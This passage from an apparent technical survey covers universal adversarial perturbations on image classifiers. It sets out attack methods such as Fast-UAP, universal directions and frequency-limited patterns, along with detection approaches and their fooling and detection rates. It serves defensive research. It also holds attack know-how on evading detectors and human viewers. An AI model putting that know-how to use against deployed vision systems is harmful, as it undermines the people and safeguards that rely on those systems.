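Photographs do not follow a Gaussian distribution. A single picture can contain both a plain sky and dense foliage, and sharp edges produce extreme values more often than a Gaussian model predicts. A threshold calculated from that model may therefore cause more false alarms than intended, so it is safer to set the threshold from the scores of real clean images. Clipping also prevents very dark and very bright areas from receiving the full pattern.

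The covariance is hard to estimate. For 150,528 pixel values it has about 11 billion distinct entries, and a sample of 50,000 photographs would show no variation in more than 100,000 directions. S would then have no inverse, which the formula for the score requires, so a practical detector needs a simpler model of images.

The assumption that the defender knows v is the least realistic. If the defender doesn't know v, the index falls by an amount that depends on what they know instead. Suppose the true pattern has an index of 5.

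- **A different pattern.** A detector built for the wrong pattern has an index of 5c, where c is the normalised inner product of the two patterns after weighting by S⁻¹. If c is 0.1, the index falls to 0.5 and the hit rate to 13%.
- **A list that includes the pattern.** The defender can calculate a score for every pattern on the list and use the highest. With 1,000 patterns whose scores are independent, the threshold must rise to about 3.9 standard deviations to keep false alarms at 5%. The hit rate is then about 87%.
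- **Nothing at all.** The defender can measure only how unusual the image is in general, with the score (x − m)′S⁻¹(x − m). For 150,528 values, this score has a standard deviation of about 549 on clean images, and the pattern raises its average by 25. The index is about 0.05.

A defender loses fairly little detection power by having to test for a long list of candidate patterns, but loses almost all of it without any candidates. This favours detectors that learn from examples of the patterns they are meant to catch.

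### A detector with one pattern per target class

Goel and Moulin (2020), in *Locally Optimal Detection of Stochastic Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, built a list-type detector for targeted perturbations, which push images towards a label the attacker chooses. Earlier work on detection had covered only ordinary universal perturbations, which push most images into a few labels. Targeted perturbations are more varied because there can be several for every class.

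In their model, the attacker chooses a target class t, draws a pattern h from a distribution for that class and adds εh to the image, where ε is the strength. The defender knows only the average pattern for each class, h̄ₜ. When ε is small, the log-likelihood ratio is approximately

−ε h̄ₜ′ ∇ln p₀(x)

with an error of order ε². The gradient ∇ln p₀(x) gives the direction in which the image would most quickly become more typical of clean images. If someone has added a pattern, that direction tends to point back against it. The detector measures this opposition for every class and takes the largest value:

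T(x) = maxₜ ( −h̄ₜ′ ∇ln p₀(x) )

For a single class, this test is locally optimal, meaning it approaches the best possible test as the pattern becomes weaker. Taking the largest value over the classes is a standard method when the target is unknown, but it is not guaranteed to be optimal in general. With Gaussian images, the gradient is −S⁻¹(x − m), and the score for each class has the same form as the score for a known pattern.

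The weak-signal approximation drops the term ½v′S⁻¹v. This is harmless with one pattern, but with many classes the term differs between them, so dropping it favours classes whose patterns have a high index.

The true distribution of photographs is unknown, so Goel and Moulin replaced it with a simpler surrogate. They converted each image to grey, cut it into tiles of 8 by 8 pixels and treated the tiles as independent draws from one Gaussian distribution. An ImageNet picture has 784 such tiles, which all share the same mean of 64 values and the same covariance matrix of 2,080 distinct entries. The surrogate ignores colour, dependence between neighbouring tiles and each tile's position in the image, such as the tendency for sky to appear at the top.

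Training has two stages. The first estimates the mean and covariance of the tiles and averages the known patterns for each class. The second adjusts all these values and the threshold to separate clean from perturbed images as well as possible. This adjustment can correct for some faults of the surrogate, but the resulting "covariance" may no longer describe real photographs, and the detector is no longer guaranteed to be locally optimal. The trained detector compares the grey image with one fixed template per class.

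### Results on nine classifiers

Goel and Moulin tested the detector on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar tiny photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNet. They computed 500 patterns for CIFAR-10 (50 per class), 1,000 for CIFAR-100 (10 per class) and 2,000 for ImageNet (2 per class). The maximum norm was 8 for the two CIFAR sets and 10 for ImageNet. Each test used 10,000 images that were not part of training.

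They compared it with the rectifying-network detector and an older method based on principal components, training all three on the new patterns. The table gives accuracy on an equal mix of clean and perturbed images.

| Images | Classifier | Locally optimal | Rectifying network | Principal components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-56 | 97.4% | 97.5% | 68% |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet-100 | 97.8% | 96.6% | 62% |
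| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 97.5% | 96.5% | 60% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-164 | 94.7% | 94.9% | 67% |
| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet-100 | 95.2% | 95.3% | 58% |
| CIFAR-100 | WRN-28-10 | 98.6% | 96.6% | 61% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 98.1% | 97.9% | 50% |
| ImageNet | GoogLeNet | 96.8% | 96.3% | 50% |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 95.3% | 94.0% | 50% |

The locally optimal detector averages 96.8% and the rectifying network 96.2%. Differences of 0.1 or 0.2 points mean little with 10,000 test images, so the two are about equal on four classifiers, and the locally optimal detector is better on the other five. This result is striking because the locally optimal detector compares images with fixed templates, while the other method uses a trained convolutional network.

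The Gaussian model may explain why the method based on principal components did no better than chance on ImageNet. It kept the 5,000 components in which photographs vary most and discarded the rest, where a weak pattern stands out. On the CIFAR sets it kept all 1,024 components and still scored at most 68%. Its final step there is a single linear boundary, which probably can't separate clean images from hundreds of patterns that point in different directions.

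These figures probably overstate how well the detector would do against new patterns. Goel and Moulin describe separate training and test images but no separate test patterns, whereas Akhtar and colleagues kept five patterns of each kind for testing.

Goel and Moulin also varied the strength ε from 0 to 1, with the false-alarm rate fixed at 5%. Both detectors had high hit rates over a wide range of ε, and on ImageNet the locally optimal detector did better against weak patterns. The later journal version, *Fast Locally Optimal Detection of Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, adds an approximate lower bound on the hit rate, which was close to the measured rate in its experiments.

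Goel (2022) reports in *Locally optimal detection and randomization defenses against universal adversarial perturbations* that attacks designed to account for the detector weakened it. Goel then tried several ways of adding randomness to the defence so that an attacker would not face a fixed target. Randomised smoothing, which combines the results from many copies of the input with random noise added, protected better than the other schemes.

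Noise can also make detection harder. In the two-component example, if the detector examines only one noisy copy, noise with a standard deviation of 10 raises the variation in the second component from 2 to 10.2 and lowers the index from 5 to about 1. Averaging the scores of many copies would recover most of that loss.

### Aligning the steps of the search

Some attack methods constrain direction in order to fool more images or to work on more networks. Dai and Shu (2019), in *Fast-UAP*, changed how the 2016 search builds up its pattern. The smallest changes that this search adds for successive images can point in different directions and partly cancel, as the length of a sum shows:

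‖a + b‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² + 2‖a‖‖b‖ cos θ

Among the changes that move the image across the decision boundary, Fast-UAP chooses the one most closely aligned with the pattern so far, because changes in similar directions add up to a greater length. Two changes of length 100 add up to a length of 193 at an angle of 30°, compared with 141 at 90°.

Dai and Shu tested both methods on seven networks with 10,000 ImageNet training images, 50,000 test images and a maximum norm of 10. To reach a fooling rate of 60% on DenseNet-121, the 2016 search took about 5,100 seconds and Fast-UAP about 1,500. On ResNet-50, the 2016 search needed about 6,500 images to reach the same rate and Fast-UAP about 2,500. Fast-UAP also achieved higher maximum fooling rates. The last two columns below are averages over the six networks not used in the search.

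| Network used in the search | Same network, 2016 search | Same network, Fast-UAP | Other networks, 2016 search | Other networks, Fast-UAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 81.5% | 90.7% | 50.0% | 63.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 87.0% | 94.9% | 21.0% | 28.1% |
| VGG-16 | 77.3% | 84.5% | 58.8% | 67.0% |
| VGG-19 | 76.1% | 80.4% | 56.0% | 63.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 81.4% | 89.6% | 51.6% | 59.3% |
| ResNet-101 | 83.8% | 90.7% | 49.5% | 58.6% |
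| ResNeXt-101 | 77.9% | 80.9% | 44.8% | 58.3% |

On average, the fooling rate rose by 6.6 points on the same network and by 9.4 points on the others. Dai and Shu left the reason for future work. Direction may not be the whole explanation, because aligned changes build up faster and may leave more pixel values at the limit of 10. The patterns could then have larger Euclidean norms than those from the 2016 search, but Dai and Shu do not compare the norms.

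Dai and Shu did not test detection, and any inference about it is subject to the same uncertainty. Increasing the perturbation's Euclidean norm without changing its direction would raise the detectability index in proportion, but changing the direction could raise or lower the index. They reported that Fast-UAP caused noticeable colour shifts under a Euclidean limit, so they used only the maximum norm.

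### A fixed direction with varying size

*Universal Adversarial Directions* (Choi and Farnia, 2022) fixes the direction of the perturbation and lets its size vary between images. The attacker adds τδ to each image x, where δ is a shared direction of length 1 and τ is a number between −ε and ε chosen for that image. The attacker can therefore weaken the pattern, reverse it or leave an image unchanged. An ordinary universal perturbation has the same τ for every image.

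Their reason for the change comes from game theory. If every image carries the same known pattern v, a classifier can subtract it and undo the attack. Choi and Farnia proved that, as a result, the game between attacker and classifier has no equilibrium in which the attacker uses one fixed, non-zero pattern. Subtraction does not work when the pattern's size varies, and under further assumptions they proved that an approximate version of the new game has an equilibrium with a single direction. In practice, subtraction would also require a detector, because subtracting v from a clean image adds −v to it.

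The method for finding δ starts from the gradient of the classifier's loss for each training image, which is the direction in which the loss increases fastest. To a first approximation, an ordinary universal perturbation follows the average of these gradients. If half of them point one way along an axis and half point the other way, the average is zero. Choi and Farnia instead use the top principal component of the gradients, which picks out such an axis because opposite gradients do not cancel. The sign of τ can then be chosen to suit each image.

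Each perturbation's Euclidean norm could be up to 10% of the average image's norm, compared with 4% in the 2016 experiments. The table shows fooling rates on ImageNet.

| Network | Ordinary gradient-based pattern | Shared direction, fixed size | Shared direction, varying size |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 71.4% | 93.6% | 96.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 56.3% | 92.2% | 94.8% |
| DenseNet-121 | 67.9% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
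| CaffeNet | 76.9% | 92.6% | 96.3% |
| VGG-19 | 79.8% | 92.2% | 94.6% |
| EfficientNet-V2-S | 78.8% | 92.7% | 95.2% |

The middle column describes an ordinary universal perturbation, since every image receives the same pattern. It averaged 92%, compared with 72% for the gradient-based pattern and 95% when the size varies. So most of the improvement came from a better direction, and varying the size added only about three points. Another method in the comparison, which does more than add a pattern, averaged 94%.

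The shared direction's advantage over the ordinary pattern depends on the budget. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, halving the budget to 5% of the average norm gave fooling rates of 51% for the shared direction and 13% for the ordinary pattern. At 2%, the rates were 6.5% and 4%.

Shared directions also transferred better than ordinary patterns, with an average fooling rate of 63% versus 42% on ImageNet networks not used to find the pattern. The shared directions found for different networks were more alike, with absolute normalised inner products between 0.13 and 0.35, compared with at most 0.01 for ordinary patterns.

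Choi and Farnia did not test detection either, but the Gaussian model allows a rough estimate. When τ varies in sign, the pattern raises the scores of some images and lowers those of others. If the index is 3 and half the images receive the pattern in reverse, a test that flags only high scores would catch about 46% of the perturbed images, compared with 91% with no reversals. Flagging both very high and very low scores, with the false alarm rate still at 5%, would raise the hit rate to 85%.

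Averaging many perturbed images reveals an ordinary universal perturbation, but it could fail altogether if δ is added to half the images and subtracted from the other half, because the positive and negative copies cancel. The defender would have to look for extra variation along δ instead. For example, in a component where clean images have a standard deviation of 2, adding 10 to half the images and subtracting 10 from the other half raises the standard deviation to 10.2.

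Similarity between the perturbation directions for different networks could also help the defender. If an inner product of 0.3 carried over to the weighted comparison, a detector with an index of 5 against the direction it was built for would have an index of 1.5 against another network's direction. With an inner product of 0.01, the index would be almost zero. Nobody appears to have checked this calculation with a real detector.

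### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

Recent work on detection rarely includes image-wide universal perturbations, but Kaul and colleagues tested their prime-rounding detector on them. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 classifier, it separated clean images from universally perturbed ones with 97.8% accuracy. The experiments used maximum norms of 4, 8 and 12, but the main results give one overall accuracy rather than one for each norm.

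Four older detectors had accuracies between 47.9% and 66.4% on the same attack. The Mahalanobis detector did best. It measures how unusual an image is with the formula for a defender who knows nothing about v, but applies it to the network's features instead of pixels and uses a separate mean for each class. On a standard image-specific attack, its accuracy was 91.3%. Kaul and colleagues set its threshold for 15% false alarms, which limits its accuracy to 92.5%. If that false alarm rate held in the test, the detector caught about 98% of the image-specific perturbations but only 48% of the universal ones. A detector that does well on image-specific attacks can therefore still miss many universal ones.

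The evidence for the new detector is still narrow. Kaul and colleagues also tested it on ImageNet and on a vision transformer, where its accuracy was at least 93.7%, but those tests did not include universal perturbations. Its accuracy was between 84% and 90% against attackers who knew its design but not its secret key. Those attacks adapted to each image separately, so it remains unclear how well the detector would detect a single adaptive pattern applied to many images.

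Other recent detectors address different threats, even when they are called "universal". In *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) use the word to mean that their detector works on many types of attack. They adapted CLIP to recognise perturbed photographs of faces and reached about 99.8% accuracy on eight attacks, none of them a universal perturbation. When they trained the detector on one attack and tested it on the others, accuracy was between 94.5% and 99.9%.

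*SpaNN* (2025) trained its detector on single patches of 32 by 32 pixels, and the detector also performed well on one or several copies of a universal patch of 50 by 50 pixels. But a patch changes a small area strongly, so this result gives little indication of how the detector would handle a weak pattern across the whole image.

*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) presents a detector for vision-language models that compares an image with many text prompts and examines the pattern of matches, including how stable it is when the image is altered slightly. The tests covered gradient-based, optimisation-based, automated and spatial attacks, and the detector kept much of its performance on attacks not used in its training.

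*USAD* (2026) applies a statistical test to a batch of images instead of judging each one alone. This approach should suit universal perturbations, although the paper's experiments use image-specific attacks. In the Gaussian model, adding the scores of n independent images that all carry the same known pattern multiplies the detectability index by √n. A pattern with an index of 0.1, almost undetectable in one image, would reach an index of 3 in a batch of 900. If only a tenth of the batch carried the pattern, the index would be about 0.3, so the method depends on the attacker using the pattern often.

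## Frequency limits based on what the eye can see

In the Gaussian model, software can detect fine patterns more easily than coarse ones because photographs vary little in fine texture. People, however, are more likely to overlook fine patterns. An attacker who makes a pattern finer to hide it from viewers may therefore make it easier for a detector to find.

The maximum norm does not account for either effect, because it sets the same limit for every pixel, whatever pattern the changes form. *Frequency-Tuned Universal Adversarial Attacks* (Deng and Karam, 2020) replaces it with 64 limits from a model of human vision, one for each of the waves that make up a small block of the image.

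### The 8 by 8 cosine transform

A block of 8 by 8 pixels holds 64 values in each colour channel. The discrete cosine transform rewrites them as a sum of 64 fixed waves, each multiplied by a coefficient that gives its strength. If x(n₁, n₂) is the pixel value in row n₁ and column n₂, both numbered from 0 to 7, the coefficient of wave (k₁, k₂) is

X(k₁, k₂) = Σ x(n₁, n₂) · c(n₁, k₁) · c(n₂, k₂)

c(n, k) = a(k) · cos( π(2n + 1)k / 16 )

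The sum runs over all 64 pixels, and a(k) is √(1/8) when k is 0 and 1/2 otherwise. Wave (0, 0) is flat, so its coefficient measures the block's average brightness. Higher values of k₁ and k₂ give finer waves, and (7, 7) comes close to a chessboard of single pixels. A 224 by 224 pixel picture has 784 such blocks in each channel.

The squares of the 64 coefficients add up to the same total as the squares of the 64 pixel values, so a pattern's Euclidean norm is the same in either form. Its maximum norm can differ between the two. A maximum-norm bound of 10 on the pixel values lets an attacker give any single wave a peak of 10 grey levels, including the waves that the eye sees best.

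### From a model of vision to 64 limits

The just-noticeable difference is the smallest change in a pattern that a viewer can see under stated conditions. Deng and Karam calculated it with a formula that Ahumada and Peterson devised for image compression in 1992. The result depends on how fine a wave looks to the viewer, measured in cycles per degree, which is the number of light-dark cycles within one degree of the field of view.

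They assumed a viewer 60 cm away from a screen with 80 pixels per inch. Each pixel then covers 0.0303 degrees, and a 224-pixel picture is about 7 cm wide. The screen's luminance ranges from 0 to 175 candelas per square metre, and the background is a mid-grey of about 88. The luminance difference T that the viewer can just see at a frequency f is

log₁₀ T = log₁₀ T₀ + K (log₁₀ f − log₁₀ f₀)²

With these assumptions, K is about 2.9 and f₀ about 5.4 cycles per degree. The eye is most sensitive at f₀, and the threshold rises for coarser or finer waves. T₀ is 0.93 for horizontal and vertical waves and up to 1.33 for diagonal ones, which people see less well.

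A second formula converts T into a threshold t for the coefficient:

t = 255 · T / ( 2 · a(k₁) · a(k₂) · 175 )

For the block's average, T is 2.97 and a(0) · a(0) is 1/8, which gives a threshold of 17.3. Deng and Karam doubled all 64 thresholds, so the limit in their experiments is 34.61. Brightening the whole block by g grey levels adds 8g to this coefficient, so the limit allows a uniform shift of 34.61/8, or about 4.3 grey levels. The table compares this with four other waves, using frequencies and pixel changes calculated from the paper's formulas.

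| Wave | Cycles per degree | Limit on the coefficient | Largest pixel change at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), the block's average | – | 34.61 | 4.3 levels |
| (0, 1) | 2.1 | 24.48 | 4.2 levels |
| (1, 3), the tightest limit | 6.5 | 6.32 | 1.5 levels |
| (4, 4) | 11.7 | 16.03 | 2.0 levels |
| (7, 7), the finest wave | 20.4 | 68.78 | 16.5 levels |

The visibility limit allows the finest wave to be eleven times as strong as wave (1, 3), with a peak well above the usual pixel bound of 10. At wave (1, 3), the pixel bound allows more than six times the strength that the visibility limit does.

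Because of the doubling, a wave at its limit is twice as strong as the model's threshold for a viewer to notice it, which matters for any claim that the perturbation is invisible.

The model is also a simplification. It has no value for the flat wave, so Deng and Karam used the threshold for the next coarsest wave. It treats each wave separately, although a universal pattern contains many at once. It assumes a plain grey background, so the limits are the same for a clear sky, where a pattern is easy to see, and for foliage, which would mask it. It describes sensitivity to brightness, but the attack applies its limits to all three colour channels.

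Viewing distance has a large effect on visibility. If the viewer moves from 60 cm to 30 cm, or zooms in by a factor of two, every wave has half as many cycles per degree. The formula's just-noticeable difference for the finest wave then falls from 34.4 to about 6.4, and a coefficient of 68.78 would be nearly eleven times that threshold. Someone inspecting a suspicious image at double size may therefore easily see a perturbation that a casual viewer would miss.

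### Fooling rates by frequency band

The attack adapts the 2016 search. It calculates each change as a set of cosine coefficients, cuts any that exceed their limits back to those limits, and converts the result to pixels. Setting a wave's limit to zero removes the wave, so Deng and Karam could confine a pattern to part of the spectrum. They grouped the waves by the sum k₁ + k₂ into a low band (0 to 3, ten waves), a middle band (4 to 10, 44 waves) and a high band (11 to 14, ten waves).

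They computed the patterns from 10,000 ImageNet training images and measured fooling rates on the 50,000 validation images. For the ordinary method in the table, they ran the 2016 search themselves with a maximum norm of 10.

| Network | Ordinary method | Middle band | Middle and high bands | All bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 84.8% | 86.4% | 90.1% | 93.5% |
| VGG19 | 86.6% | 86.0% | 90.3% | 94.5% |
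| ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 84.9% | 91.7% | 93.6% |
| ResNet-152 | 77.0% | 83.1% | 90.2% | 92.7% |
| GoogLeNet | 69.4% | 72.8% | 82.3% | 85.8% |
| Inception-v3 | 55.1% | 60.9% | 71.3% | 82.7% |

The averages are 76% for the ordinary method, 79% for the middle band, 86% for the middle and high bands, and 90% for all bands. In the paper's comparison of single bands, the middle band did much better than the low or high band, partly because it is defined to include more than two thirds of the waves.

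The patterns also worked better on other networks. Deng and Karam computed one on ResNet-152 using the middle and high bands. It fooled the other four networks on an average of 71% of images, compared with 52% for the ordinary pattern. They also tried the all-band pattern on three classifiers with a published defence against universal perturbations. On the defended VGG16, the ordinary pattern lowered accuracy from 66.3% to 62.5%, while the all-band pattern lowered it to 51.1%.

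The patterns in these comparisons differ in size. If every coefficient reached its limit, the root-mean-square change would be 13.7 levels for the middle band, 22.5 for the middle and high bands and 23.5 for all bands, whereas the ordinary method cannot exceed 10. Deng and Karam found that many coarse coefficients sat at their limits while the finer ones clustered closer to zero, so real patterns are smaller than these maxima. Still, the experiments did not match the methods on Euclidean norm, so some of the higher fooling rate may come from a larger norm rather than a better choice of frequencies.

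### Pictures instead of viewers

Deng and Karam support their claims about visibility with example pictures and enlarged details, but did not test it on people. In the pictures, low-band patterns cause blotches of colour, middle-band patterns form spiral textures, and high-band patterns are sparse but locally intense. Deng and Karam call the combination of middle and high bands nearly imperceptible. They claim only that the all-band pattern, which has the highest fooling rates, is about as visible as the ordinary one.

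Their follow-up, *Towards Imperceptible Universal Attacks on Texture Recognition* (Deng and Karam, 2020), is no stronger on this point. They attacked 24 classifiers of materials and textures, using separate multipliers for the coarse and fine limits. On five of the six image collections, they set the coarse multiplier to zero for most or all classifiers and let the finest waves reach 1.5 to 3 times the modelled just-noticeable difference. The average fooling rate was 86%, compared with 84% for the best comparison method with a maximum norm of 10.

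Deng and Karam judged visibility with a similarity score designed for textures, again alongside example pictures. Raising the coarse multiplier lowered the similarity much more than raising the fine one, which fits the theory. But in one comparison a rival method scored better, although they considered its pattern plainly more visible. They attributed this to colour distortions that the score did not register, so the score cannot settle whether viewers would notice these patterns.

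In the follow-up, Deng and Karam retrained the classifiers on universal perturbations to make them more resistant, then computed new perturbations against the retrained classifiers. On photographs of materials, the comparison attack cut average accuracy from 78.6% to 17.7%, while the frequency-limited attack cut it to 5.4%, almost as low as without the retraining. Training against perturbations under one kind of limit may therefore give little protection against perturbations under another.

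### Why networks follow fine patterns

Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Through the Lens of Deep Steganography*, found that classifiers do not rely on coarse content as people do. The tighter limits on coarse waves therefore hinder the attacker less than they otherwise would. The researchers made hybrid images that combine the coarse content of one photograph with the fine content of another. To a person, such an image looks mostly like the photograph that supplied the coarse part.

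VGG19 instead classified the pictures by their fine content more often. With the dividing line at ten cycles across the picture, it gave the label of the fine-content photograph in 20.4% of cases and that of the coarse-content photograph in 0.5%. When it received only one part, its accuracy was 31.1% with the fine part and 10.6% with the coarse part. Only about 1% of the frequencies count as coarse, but they carry what a viewer mainly sees.

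This suggests how one pattern can override thousands of unrelated photographs. Photographs have little energy at the high frequencies to which the network responds strongly, so they interfere little with a fine pattern. Zhang and colleagues tested this by adding content from different frequency ranges to photographs and checking whether the network's output for the combined image was closer to its output for the photograph alone or for the added content alone. Stronger additions influenced the output more, but frequency mattered more than strength.

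Photographs with a lot of fine detail should therefore be harder to attack, and they were. Zhang and colleagues computed a pattern to make a classifier label every image "red panda". It succeeded on all images of the least resistant classes, such as plain white washbasins, but on only about 40% of images of the most resistant classes, which have repetitive detail like a peacock's feathers. The attack therefore works best on plain images, where the pattern is also easiest to see.

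Zhang and colleagues also put frequency filters into the search. Smoothing the pattern lowered its fooling rate. Removing the coarse waves lowered it much less, from 94.4% to 90.1% on VGG19 and from 86.7% to 78.4% on ResNet-152, the worst case of five networks. They describe the filtered pattern as much less visible, again based on example pictures. They conclude that a universal perturbation that fools most images is strictly a high-frequency phenomenon.

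The two teams define "high" frequency differently, which is why that conclusion seems to conflict with Deng and Karam's strong results for the middle band. Wave (0, 1) of an 8 by 8 block repeats every 16 pixels, or 14 times across a 224-pixel picture, so every wave in the block except the flat one would count as high-frequency in the hybrid images. In both studies, the coarsest waves contribute little, and the attack does not depend on the very finest ones alone.

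This account may not fully apply to newer models. *Exploring the Adversarial Robustness of CLIP for AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) found that perturbations made against detectors of AI-generated images were strongest at medium-high frequencies when the detector was a convolutional network, and at medium-low frequencies when it was based on CLIP. In *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026), image-specific attacks on vision-language models succeeded almost as often with only low frequencies (79%) as with only high ones (82%), at a maximum norm of 8. If universal patterns behave the same way, attackers could use coarser patterns against these models, which would be easier for people to see but might not be easier for software to detect.

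### Are fine patterns easier for software to find?

In photographs, a wave's natural standard deviation is roughly inversely proportional to its frequency. The finest wave has about 3.1 times the frequency of wave (1, 3), so at equal strength its detectability index would be about 3.1 times as high. The visibility limits also allow it to be 10.9 times as strong, so at those limits its index would be about 34 times that of wave (1, 3). On this rough estimate, a detector that knows the pattern has the greatest advantage on the waves an attacker can make strongest without people seeing them.

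*A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations* (Corbino, 2026) comes closest to testing this directly. Its detector divides the sum of the squared differences between neighbouring pixels by the sum of the squared pixel values. Fine patterns raise this ratio because they change sharply from one pixel to the next. The detector needs no training and no access to the classifier.

Corbino applied three perturbations with a maximum norm of 16 to a photograph of peppers. A one-step attack raised the ratio to between 4.1 and 5.0 times its clean value, depending on how the software estimated the differences. A stronger, 20-step attack raised it to between 1.9 and 2.2 times. A smooth wave with the same peak, which was not designed to fool the classifier, changed it by less than 1%. The wave had about a quarter of the one-step attack's energy, a difference far too small to explain why it changed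 the ratio so much less.

This is good evidence that such a detector responds to fine detail, but poor evidence that it would work in practice. A test on one photograph can't give a hit rate or a false alarm rate, and a clean picture of gravel could well have a higher ratio than a perturbed picture of a wall. Both attacks were also image-specific rather than universal. The 20-step attack fooled the classifier more convincingly than the other attack while leaving a weaker trace. Corbino accepts that an attacker who optimised against the ratio could bring it close to its clean value.

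Larger tests come from steganalysis, the detection of messages hidden in pictures. In *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses*, Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2020) trained a steganalysis network, which preserves fine signals that ordinary classifiers average away. At a false alarm rate of 5%, it detected between 93% and 95% of images from four image-specific attacks. The changes made by one of these attacks had an average Euclidean norm of only 84, or about 0.2 grey levels per value, which is far too small for people to see.

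Detection became harder when the attacker took the detector into account. Bonnet and colleagues fitted the changes to each picture, favouring places where the image already varies and coordinating the changes between neighbouring pixels and colours. The detector's hit rate dropped from 93% to 44%, and to 21% when the attack had more freedom, although the average norm of the changes rose from 84 to 168 and then to 232. The pictures still looked unaltered to the researchers. A universal perturbation can't adapt to each picture, which may make it easier to detect than an image-specific one, but Bonnet and colleagues did not test universal perturbations.

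### Frequency detectors on universal perturbations

Zhang and colleagues write that detecting a universal perturbation "should not be a challenging task" because of its high-frequency content, but they did not build a detector to test this.

Wang, Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-Frequency Discriminability for Revealing Adversarial Perturbations*, tested a frequency-based detector on universal perturbations. The detector breaks an image into waves partly confined to one region, adds up the coefficients within each frequency band, and passes the totals to a support vector machine. A secret key determines which waves it uses, so an attacker cannot easily avoid them. After training on ImageNet, it identified universal perturbations in three face datasets with at least 99.2% accuracy.

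Training on faces and testing on ImageNet gave much worse results. The false alarm rates below are calculated from the published accuracy and hit rate.

| Training images | Accuracy on ImageNet | Hit rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEDS faces | 79.9% | 95.0% | 35% |
| PubFig faces | 77.2% | 98.9% | 45% |
| Multi-PIE faces | 58.8% | 99.9% | 82% |

The detectors still caught nearly all the perturbed images, but they also flagged a large share of clean ones. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the narrow range of the training images. Faces are mostly smooth, so a detector trained on them probably mistakes the natural texture of grass or fur for a perturbation. Photographs have low variation at high frequencies only on average, so a detector that relies on this property needs training images as varied as the images it will be used on.

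Image processing can cause the same confusion. *Detection of Adversarial Attacks on Super-Resolvers Using Spectral Features* (2026) covers software that enlarges pictures and adds fine detail by design, so a detector for this software must separate genuine detail from malicious detail. Wang and colleagues found that noise and compression can also trigger their detector, though adding examples of harmless noise to the training set largely solved this.

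Researchers disagree about which frequencies image-specific attacks change most. *FeatureLens* (2025) includes the balance between low, middle and high bands among its 51 measurements, on the grounds that attacks tend to strengthen high frequencies. *DE-FIVE* (2026), a detector of malicious image prompts, also uses the ratio of high to low frequencies, but cites earlier work in which attacked images had weaker high frequencies. *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (2024) found most of the change in the upper part of the low bands and could not separate it cleanly from the photograph. Differences in attacks, models and definitions of the bands probably explain some of the disagreement.

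A detector can also use frequency indirectly, by checking how much a model's response depends on it. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) blurs each picture and compares CLIP's features before and after. Blurring changes the features sharply for attacked pictures but only slightly for clean ones. This test should work even on pictures with natural texture, as long as the model doesn't depend on that texture. It would presumably miss attacks that survive the blur, such as the coarse, image-specific perturbations in *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026), which concentrate their energy near the lowest frequencies.

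None of these studies measures how the detection of universal perturbations varies by frequency band. Akhtar and colleagues also used cosine coefficients, but their accuracy figures combine all frequencies. A direct test would compute universal patterns in Deng and Karam's low, middle and high bands, scale them until viewers noticed each equally often, and then run the same detector on all three at a fixed false alarm rate. If the hypothesis is right, the detector's hit rate should rise from the low band to the high one. Until someone runs such a test, the conflict between human and machine visibility remains a well-founded prediction for universal perturbations, because experiments have supported it only for image-specific ones.

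## Limits on the sign, range and location of pixel changes

Norm bounds and frequency limits apply only to the pattern. The classifier receives the finished image, whose pixel values must stay between 0 and 255, so the actual change to a photograph can differ from the pattern. Other constraints may determine whether pixel values rise or fall, or which pixels can change.

### Four separate limits

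| Limit | Rule for a pixel value x and its change v | Does it depend on the photograph? |
|---|---|---|
| Range of the perturbation | −10 ≤ v ≤ 10 | No |
| Valid range of the image | 0 ≤ x + v ≤ 255 | Yes |
| Sign | v ≥ 0 at every pixel, or v ≤ 0 at every pixel | No |
| Location | v = 0 except at a permitted set or number of pixels | No |

Limiting every pixel change to between −10 and 10 is the same as limiting the perturbation's maximum norm to 10. Dai and Shu enforce this by clipping the perturbation to that range after every addition. Physics can also limit the sign of the changes. *GhostImage* (2020) notes that an attacker who projects light at a camera can only add light. Limits on location often replace the limit on range. For example, *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) allows at most k pixels to change, but each can take any valid value.

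The perturbation budget and the valid pixel range of 0 to 255 together limit how much each pixel can change. With a budget of c, the change to a pixel of value x must lie between max(−c, −x) and min(c, 255 − x). For c = 10, a pixel of value 4 can change by −4 to +10, and a pixel of value 250 by −10 to +5.

*Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) proves that, under the maximum norm, a search can find the nearest permitted change by applying the norm budget and the pixel range one after the other. It also shows that this generally fails under the Euclidean norm. Suppose two pixels have proposed changes of −20 and −15, the Euclidean budget is 10, and the first pixel is already black. Scaling the changes to fit the budget gives −8 and −6, and clipping then removes the −8. The result has a norm of 6, although the nearest permitted change (0 and −10) uses the whole budget.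 Dark or bright images can therefore receive a smaller change than the stated Euclidean budget allows.

### How clipping alters a fixed pattern

If a pattern subtracts 10 from a pixel of value 4, the result would be −6. Clipping sets it to 0, so the pixel decreases by only 4. A pixel of value 100 decreases by the full 10. The change made by one fixed pattern therefore differs slightly from photograph to photograph. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) illustrates this with a picture of a lemon, in which the contours of the perturbation follow those of the lemon more closely after clipping.

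The effect is greatest in areas of pure black or white. If a pattern adds 10 to half the values and subtracts 10 from the other half, only the additions take effect in a black area, so the changes are 0 and +10. This is the same as brightening the area uniformly by 5 levels and adding the original pattern at half strength.

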